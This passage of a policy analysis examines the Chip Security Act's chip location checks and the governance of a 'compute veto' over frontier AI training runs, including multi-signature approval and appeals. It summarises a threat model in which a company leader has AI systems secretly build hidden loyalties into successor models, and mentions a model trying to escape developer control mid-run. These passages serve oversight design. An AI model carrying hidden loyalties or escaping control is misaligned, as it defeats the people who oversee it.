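CSET concluded that such a system was viable at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would help enforcement mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. CSET also thought the method had serious shortcomings that its supporters had paid too little attention to, including limited precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles. That would distinguish Singapore from China, but not an approved data centre from a warehouse across town.

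The study suggests letting companies try different methods first. Commerce could then mandate the best one or keep letting them choose. The study also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, because each seller could otherwise lose track of a chip after selling it. That body could be Commerce's export control bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a designer that ran them would have to report its own customers and might lose sales.

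Huizenga's text fits the first suggestion well because it allows a choice of methods. It does not create the central body, but Commerce could build one around the optional record of chips.

### Remote disabling

If a chip failed its location check, the automatic response would be at most a report to Commerce, after the company had had reasonable time to repair the mechanism. The bill does not require a way to switch chips off, so the chip could keep working while investigators looked for it.

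The June text ends with a list of limits. Nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The bill also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, so designers could presumably meet the requirement with software or firmware.

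These limits prevent anyone from reading the bill as an order to install kill switches, but they do not forbid Commerce to require them under another law, and a separate clause preserves its existing export control powers. The later assessments must also examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and Commerce may then require "enhanced" mechanisms. A future commerce secretary might argue that these include a remote lock. A chip company would reply that Congress had singled out kill switches as something it did not want, and a court could well agree. If Congress wants to rule out kill switches, it would be clearer to write that Commerce may not require them.

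### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, two months after the bill's introduction, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had security "backdoors". Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China to comply with US export controls. The US government had blocked its sale in April and then agreed in July to let sales resume. The Chinese regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

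The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had either function. The chip was also legal to sell in China, so a check for smuggling would not have flagged it there. But Foster's original plan had included blocking chips from booting, and a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether Congress would revive that idea.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that they should never have backdoors or kill switches. He called a built-in kill switch a permanent weakness that the owner could not control and hackers could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the plan.

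Reber objected less to functions that customers choose to switch on, such as software for finding or wiping a lost phone. His security argument is strong against a remote lock, because a stolen key or a mistake could stop thousands of machines, but it is weaker against location checks. An attacker who broke into the landmark servers might learn where chips were, or make honest owners look like smugglers, but could not use the servers to turn the chips off. Remote locks and location checks still raise a similar worry for a Chinese regulator, because both would give a foreign government some influence over machines that customers had already paid for and received.

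### Is tracking feasible?

The American chip industry's main objection in 2026 was practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga added that the bill reflected technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry.

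Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he recalled Nvidia's representatives answering the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in showing that it would work, so his memory of a private conversation is limited evidence.

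Nvidia's next decision supports him. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for customers who wanted to follow their chips' performance. On 30 November 2026 it decided to make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim of helping to fight "possible smuggling and diversion". The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delay, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

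Tracking is now hard to call untested. But 100,000 chips is only about 1% of the roughly 10 million Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, and Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement. The first users also chose to install the tool, and tracking their chips is much easier than tracking those of a smuggler who wants to defeat it. The industry association may have been thinking of that harder task, or of the difficulty for chip designers that have less of the necessary software. If it meant the harder task, Nvidia could be right that it can build the system, and the association could be right to doubt that it would catch determined smugglers. CSET's own view is close to this.

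### The bill's progress through Congress

Huizenga first drafted an amendment to attach the measure to a defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but this did not get it into law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often attach measures to it that might stall alone.

The Chip Security Act's prospects improved in July 2026. *Tech* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026), a news report that the Republican senator Jim Banks reposted, described a plan to add the act to the Senate's defence bill with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. China's government denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Democrats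 held up the defence bill that week over the Iran war and the cost of the package rather than the chip measures.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the bill's negotiators. He first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that the defence package could appear within days. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

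In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was likely to become law soon, though its wording could still change. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, persuaded Congress to drop a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

### What tracking would add at home

The June text excludes chips in the United States. An American developer training at Colossus 2 or another domestic site would face no location check, and Commerce would gain no power to stop the run. If the developer rented chips abroad, the bill could cover them, but only to verify that they had not gone to a forbidden country. The provider could satisfy that requirement with an attestation, regardless of what the developer was training.

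Extending the checks to American sites would not reveal a training run, because a chip's location does not show whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. Nor does it show who is renting the chip. At an accuracy of 20 miles, the system might not distinguish Colossus 1 from Colossus 2, which are both in the Memphis area. Location checks also do not detect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, the subject of Commerce's November rule.

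Nvidia may learn more about future clusters from its sales process. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that neoclouds must name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. If those answers are honest, they show who plans to use a large cluster before it exists, which is closer to what a compute veto needs than a signal from a chip already installed.

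A record of chips could still support a veto that worked by other means, such as licensing large training runs. The licensing authority would want to know about every cluster big enough for such a run, and domestic records would make those clusters harder to hide.

The foreign records that the bill already allows might help sooner. If a court or agency stopped a run in the United States, the developer could try to take its saved weights to a data centre abroad. Commerce could look up which foreign sites had tens of thousands of advanced American chips and who was using them, and ask the sites' operators or their governments to refuse to host the run. The records would not cover Huawei's chips or older American chips that had not moved. They would also be useful only if Commerce chose to keep them.

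Location checks would also give designers practice with some parts of an operating licence, such as signed replies, secure firmware and servers that handle very large numbers of chips. Unlike a chip that only has its location checked, a licensed chip stops when it gets no valid answer. Foster plans to return to that idea in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. To create a veto over American developers, such a bill would have to cover chips in the United States and require regular renewals, not just one check at the start.

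## Who would gain power from a compute veto, and how it could be limited

Representative Foster's planned licence for AI chips would give its issuer a say over which frontier models developers can train. Supporters and critics of a compute veto both worry about concentrated power, but supporters worry mainly about the developer's power and critics about the power of whoever could stop the developer.

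### The argument from AI-enabled coups

Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them can stop the attempt by refusing. The research organisation Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI far more capable than the models of the time could remove this obstacle, because a small group could replace these people with AI systems that obey only the group.

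The report covers heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, until secretly loyal models were running military equipment. A few executives could also keep the best models to themselves and use millions of copies to plan a takeover or hack into weapons.

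Forethought therefore recommends spreading authority over AI development among several parties, through strong, independent boards inside the companies and contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects. It does not recommend a veto for cloud companies or chip makers. Its closest suggestion is to encourage "vertical disintegration", in which separate companies handle successive stages of production, such as making chips, running clusters and training models.

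An outside compute provider could still act as a check if a chief executive had replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI systems. Nobody inside could object to a secret training run, but the provider's staff would work for someone else and could see that a large run was under way. The chief executive could remove this check alone only by moving to another provider or buying a cluster.

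A compute provider can measure how much computation a training run uses, but it can't tell whether the run is giving a model a hidden loyalty. Such a run might also be small. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, that is less than 10^25 FLOP, which is well below a threshold of 10^26 and would take 100,000 H100s under three days. Forethought suggests stricter approval for internal projects that use a lot of compute, because they are more likely to produce hidden loyalties that others can't detect. But a leader who already had a capable enough model could attempt a coup without training another one.

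A veto could make a coup easier. Forethought considers the danger much greater when one project is far ahead of the rest, and a compute holder that blocked every developer except its favourite would create that situation.

Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as one example of shared authority. In it, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave up this right in 1948, when the United States had the bombs and Britain had none. A veto written into an agreement may not last if the party that holds it has nothing else to bargain with. Compute providers are in a stronger position than Britain was, because they own the machines.

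### How few companies could hold a veto

According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia designed the chips that provided over 66% of AI computing capacity, and five companies owned about 71% of that capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the wider market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024. Nearly all of these companies have a stake in the success of a frontier developer.

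| Company | Role in AI compute | Interest in a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs most AI chips | Reportedly guarantees part of the financing of OpenAI's Ohio site |
| Google | Largest owner, with about 25% of AI compute, and designer of TPUs | Owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | One of the five largest owners | Held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 |
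| Amazon | One of the five largest owners | Has invested in Anthropic |
| Meta | One of the five largest owners | Owns Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Oracle | One of the five largest owners | Supplies OpenAI, a very large customer |
| SpaceX | Owns the Colossus data centres | Trains Grok and rents chips to Anthropic |

This concentration tends to reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. If one of these companies could also stop its rivals' training runs, it could interrupt the cycle for everyone else.

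### How a holder could abuse the power

Google supplies Anthropic with chips and also competes with it. If Google had a veto, it could delay a training run that threatened Gemini and give safety as the reason. Requesting another month of tests would do similar damage to an outright refusal and be harder to challenge. Even an honest veto holder would need to know what a developer was planning, including the size and timing of the run, and a competitor would find that information useful even if it approved the run. Sastry and colleagues warn that anyone voting on a training run needs enough detail to judge it, and that some of that detail may be commercially sensitive.

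A veto holder could also extort the developer. If a veto left 100,000 H100s idle at a cost of $4.8 million a day, the developer would save money by paying the holder $4 million a day to drop a baseless objection, even before counting lost sales. The holder might instead demand shares, early access to the model or a longer contract. Musk has claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" from Anthropic if its AI harmed humanity, a safety condition that could easily also serve a competitor.

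A government could pressure the veto holder, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's suppliers, or take control of compute itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of goods and services needed for national defence. On a literal reading, the president could direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or a court.

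Sastry and colleagues list further political risks. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors, and governments with central control over compute might suppress dissent or make poor economic decisions. There are also technical risks, since hackers could attack a remote off-switch and spies could steal a central record of everyone's training plans.

One reply is that much of this power already exists. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machines today, and contracts often give it wide discretion to do so. A law that allowed refusals only on stated grounds could leave Anthropic and OpenAI better protected than they are now. That argument doesn't apply to Google, Meta or SpaceX, which train on their own machines. Licensed chips would give outsiders a power over these companies that no outsider has now.

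### Amazon and Parler

Cloud companies have already cut off customers in disputes unrelated to AI training. On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend the site's cloud account the following night. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material. It offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move to another host.

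Parler had little more than a day's notice of the suspension, although Amazon had been complaining about the posts since November. The contract provided no independent appeal, so Parler sued in federal court in Seattle on 11 January, when its site was already offline. It argued that Amazon had to give it 30 days to correct any breach. It also accused Amazon of favouring Twitter, a competitor that had recently agreed to use Amazon's cloud.

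On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's service. She found that the contract probably allowed immediate suspension for violating Amazon's content rules, and that Parler had offered very little evidence of a plot to help Twitter. Parler returned with another host on 15 February, after five weeks offline. It dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court instead.

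Ten days is fast for a court, but it could still be too slow for an AI developer. It is about a third of the time a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer would also have more trouble finding a new host than Parler did, because Parler needed only ordinary servers, while a frontier run needs one of the few very large clusters.

Parler's accusation that Amazon favoured Twitter also shows why a veto holder's commercial ties matter. The judge found little support for the accusation, and Amazon had a plausible separate reason to act. But a customer that suspects favouritism needs mostly the provider's internal records to prove it, and is unlikely to have them in the first ten days of a lawsuit.

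### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The second case began on 6 August 2025, when the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In May, Microsoft (2025) had described an earlier review that found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August Microsoft opened a new review with the law firm Covington & Burling.

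Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services on 25 September, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. The company had relied on its own business records, including records of how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services, and had not looked at the customer's data.

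Smith wrote that Microsoft had told the ministry about the decision and discussed it with them, but he didn't mention a notice period or a way to appeal. The ministry kept other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity. This cut-off was much narrower than Parler's, and it suggests that a provider can sometimes stop one use without closing a customer's whole account.

Microsoft's cutoff probably didn't stop the Israeli military unit's surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the *Guardian*'s report, seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to an extract in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment.

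In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings. On 4 June Microsoft announced that the inquiry was complete and its factual findings had not changed, and promised stricter human rights checks (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, 2026). The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that the investigators never examined the contents of the military data. Lawyers directed both of the internal reviews, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. Microsoft chose and hired the outside firm, and nobody independent of the company decided whether the customer had broken the rules.

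Both companies acted after intense public attention, and both relied on their own terms of service. Microsoft's case is closer to a hidden training run, because a provider that respects its customers' privacy has to infer what they are doing from usage records. Those records helped Microsoft confirm an accusation, but its first review had missed the problem. The cut-off came 50 days after the *Guardian*'s report, enough time for 100,000 H100s to perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

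### Fixed rules or case-by-case decisions

One way to limit a veto holder's power is to replace its discretion with fixed rules. The law could, for example, require a security audit before any training run above a certain size. A developer that passed would automatically receive permission, so the holder could not refuse because it disliked the developer's politics or wanted its customers.

For licensed chips, Petrie and colleagues distinguish between rules that apply to every chip and licences granted at the issuer's discretion. Whoever writes the common rules can't easily single out one company. An issuer with discretion can respond to facts that a chip can't detect, such as a failed audit or a broken law, but can also target a particular developer.

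Uniform rules can still favour someone. If rule-makers banned all new runs above 10^27 FLOP just after one developer had finished a larger one, that developer would keep its lead. Fixed rules are also easier to plan around, since a developer that knows the exact limit can stop just below it. Nobody can list every warning sign in advance, either. If a model tried to escape its developer's control halfway through an approved run, a rule based only on the initial audit would let the run continue.

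A sensible compromise would use fixed rules for ordinary approvals and keep a narrow emergency power for new evidence of danger. An emergency order could expire after a few days unless another body confirmed it. Providers could also warn the developer first, then pause one job, and close the account only as a last resort. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that cloud companies could supply such graduated sanctions if they answered to a wider community and not just to a state.

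Petrie and colleagues suggest another limit, a permanent set of permitted activities that they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run, and so could approved versions of popular models. The veto holder could then stop Anthropic's next training run but not cut off people who use an approved version of Claude, so it would have much less leverage. But if an approved model later proved dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw its permission.

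Developers could also bind themselves. In another proposal from the same report, owners would commit their chips to certain rules for a fixed period, with no way to back out early. Rivals could make matching commitments, which their chips would confirm. No outside authority would gain power over anyone, but a developer that didn't want the limits could decline to join.

### Keeping rivals away from the decision

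Barring companies with a stake in a competing developer from holding a veto would address the most obvious conflict of interest. Read strictly, the rule would disqualify Google, Meta and SpaceX, which train their own models, and Amazon and Microsoft, which have invested in developers. It might also disqualify Nvidia because of its reported guarantee for OpenAI's site. Of the companies in the table, only Oracle would have a reasonable case for keeping a veto, and it would probably hesitate to refuse a customer as large as OpenAI.

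Some companies further up the supply chain, such as ASML, have weaker ties to particular developers but can't stop a training run on chips that are already installed. So the ban would leave almost nobody who was both impartial and able to act.

It would be better to separate the decision to stop a training run from the ability to stop it. Sastry and colleagues argue that cloud companies should not make the decision themselves, because they profit from granting access and may grant too much of it. They suggest that regulators set the conditions for access and cloud companies enforce them, much as hosting companies take down illegal drug markets. Google could then operate an off switch for Anthropic's training run without deciding when to use it. An inspector would still have to check that Google followed orders promptly and equally, since it could otherwise stop a rival's run within an hour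 but take a week to stop one at its own laboratory.

This transfers the power to the regulator, so the choice of regulator matters more. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts for a government-run AI project. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or reject new training runs. A similar board could oversee private developers, but if one president could appoint and dismiss all its members, that president could control every frontier run in the country.

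### Three signatures out of five

Several independent bodies could share the decision. Sastry and colleagues describe a "start switch" that works only when the required parties have signed digitally. They suggest government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as signers.

Suppose a training run needs approval from three of five signers. Someone would have to win over three of them either to get a dangerous run approved or to block a safe one, because if only two refused, the other three could still sign.

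Requiring more signatures makes it harder to wrongly permit a run but easier to wrongly block one. If a run needs *k* signatures from *n* signers, any *k* signers can permit it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. With five signers, these two numbers always add up to six. The table also shows how likely each kind of abuse would be if each signer had an independent 10% chance of giving in to bribes or threats.

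| Signatures needed | Signers needed to permit a dangerous run | Signers needed to block a safe run | Chance that enough would permit it | Chance that enough would block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

If all five had to sign, a dangerous run would almost never be approved, but any one signer could demand concessions from a developer in return for signing. Sastry and colleagues note that shared control can spread power by preventing one party from acting alone, but can also give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto.

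*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the opposite arrangement for licences between states, in which a licence would need a signature from only one of several major states. A state's chips would then stop working only if all of them refused to sign. That would reassure a state that feared that rivals would shut down its chips, but any one signer could also approve a dangerous training run.

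More signers can make both kinds of abuse harder. With seven signers and four signatures required, it takes four signers to permit or block a run, and the chance of each kind of abuse falls to about 0.3% on the same assumptions. But more people would see the developer's plans, and decisions would probably take longer.

These odds depend on the signers being independent. If a run needs three of five signatures and one government appoints three of the signers, that government can permit or block any run by itself. Auditors who depend on developers for income may also give in to pressure together. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to test claims about frontier models, so a signer might have to rely on the companies it was supposed to check.

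Requiring several signatures also protects licensed chips against the theft of a single signing key. Petrie leaves open who should sign, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possibilities.

When a chip needs regular renewals, absent signers matter as much as corrupt ones. Suppose each of the five signers has a 5% chance of being unavailable on any given day. If three signatures are enough, a 29-day training run with daily renewals has about a 3% chance of losing at least one day, but if all five must sign, it is almost certain to lose several.

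Signers could instead approve a run once, after which it would continue unless three of them objected. The developer would then benefit if signers were absent, even when they most needed to act. Alternatively, any one signer could pause a run for three days, with three objections needed to stop it for longer. A pause would cost about $14 million on the 100,000-chip cluster, which is a large loss but much less harmful than a permanent refusal. If each signer could do this once per run, five hostile signers could extend a 29-day run to 44 days, so the law might also require signers to give reasons for a pause.

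### Only the largest runs

A veto could also apply only to a few very large runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a training threshold that rises over time for this purpose. It notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each only once or twice a year. If five developers each trained two such models a year, the signers would have ten decisions to make and could examine each one carefully.

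Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from controls. They would also restrict compute controls to dangers so severe that punishment afterwards would not be enough, and review the thresholds at least once a year. These limits would protect universities, small companies and ordinary cloud customers, but they would do little for a company like Anthropic, because a competitor that controls compute would most want to stop the largest runs.

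A rising threshold also allows more capable models to be trained without approval. Suppose the threshold started at 10^27 FLOP and rose fivefold in a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown. If the compute needed to reach a given capability also fell by two-thirds over that year, a run just below the new threshold of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP today. With a fixed threshold, those more capable models would need approval, but so would models from many developers no longer close to the frontier.

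The better option depends on the danger. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers with enormous clusters, as long as more compute keeps producing better results. A rising threshold is reasonable if the main worry is one developer getting far ahead of the rest. If the main worry is a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient. Ansari adds that a limit on training doesn't cover the improvements developers can make afterward by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question.

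### Reasons and appeals

Sastry and colleagues want any control over compute to come with public reports, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and a chance to go to court. For a veto on a training run, the most important safeguards are written reasons and a quick appeal.

The developer should receive the full reasons on the day of the refusal. The public could get a shorter version without trade secrets. Approvals should also be public, because a developer can show unfair treatment only by comparing its case with others. Some evidence could come from cryptography. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a statement about its planned run, such as its maximum size, without revealing anything else. Petrie and colleagues would like licensing authorities to be able to prove which licences they had issued or withheld, though it is harder to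 prove that a licence was withheld.

Courts can rule fairly quickly when they have to. Parler got its first ruling ten days after it sued, and Anthropic got its injunction against the Pentagon after 17 days. But the judges in both cases dealt mainly with contracts, statutes and public statements. A dispute over whether half-trained weights are dangerous would need technical experts, ideally ones the court had chosen before any case arose.

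The law also has to specify whether the run can continue while the appeal is pending. If a review takes 14 days and the run continues, 100,000 H100s perform another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of a 10^26 FLOP run. The same number of GB200s, using 8-bit numbers, perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for two such runs. If the run stops instead, the H100s sit idle at a cost of about $67 million, and a veto holder could impose that cost by filing an objection it expected to lose.

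When a veto is meant to prevent catastrophes, the training run should normally stop during the appeal, provided the signers have given specific evidence and the review has a firm deadline. Compensating the developer for mistaken refusals could make this fairer, but if the veto holder had to pay each time, it might approve a run it had good reason to fear. A public fund could pay for honest mistakes instead, and only signers who acted in bad faith would face personal penalties.
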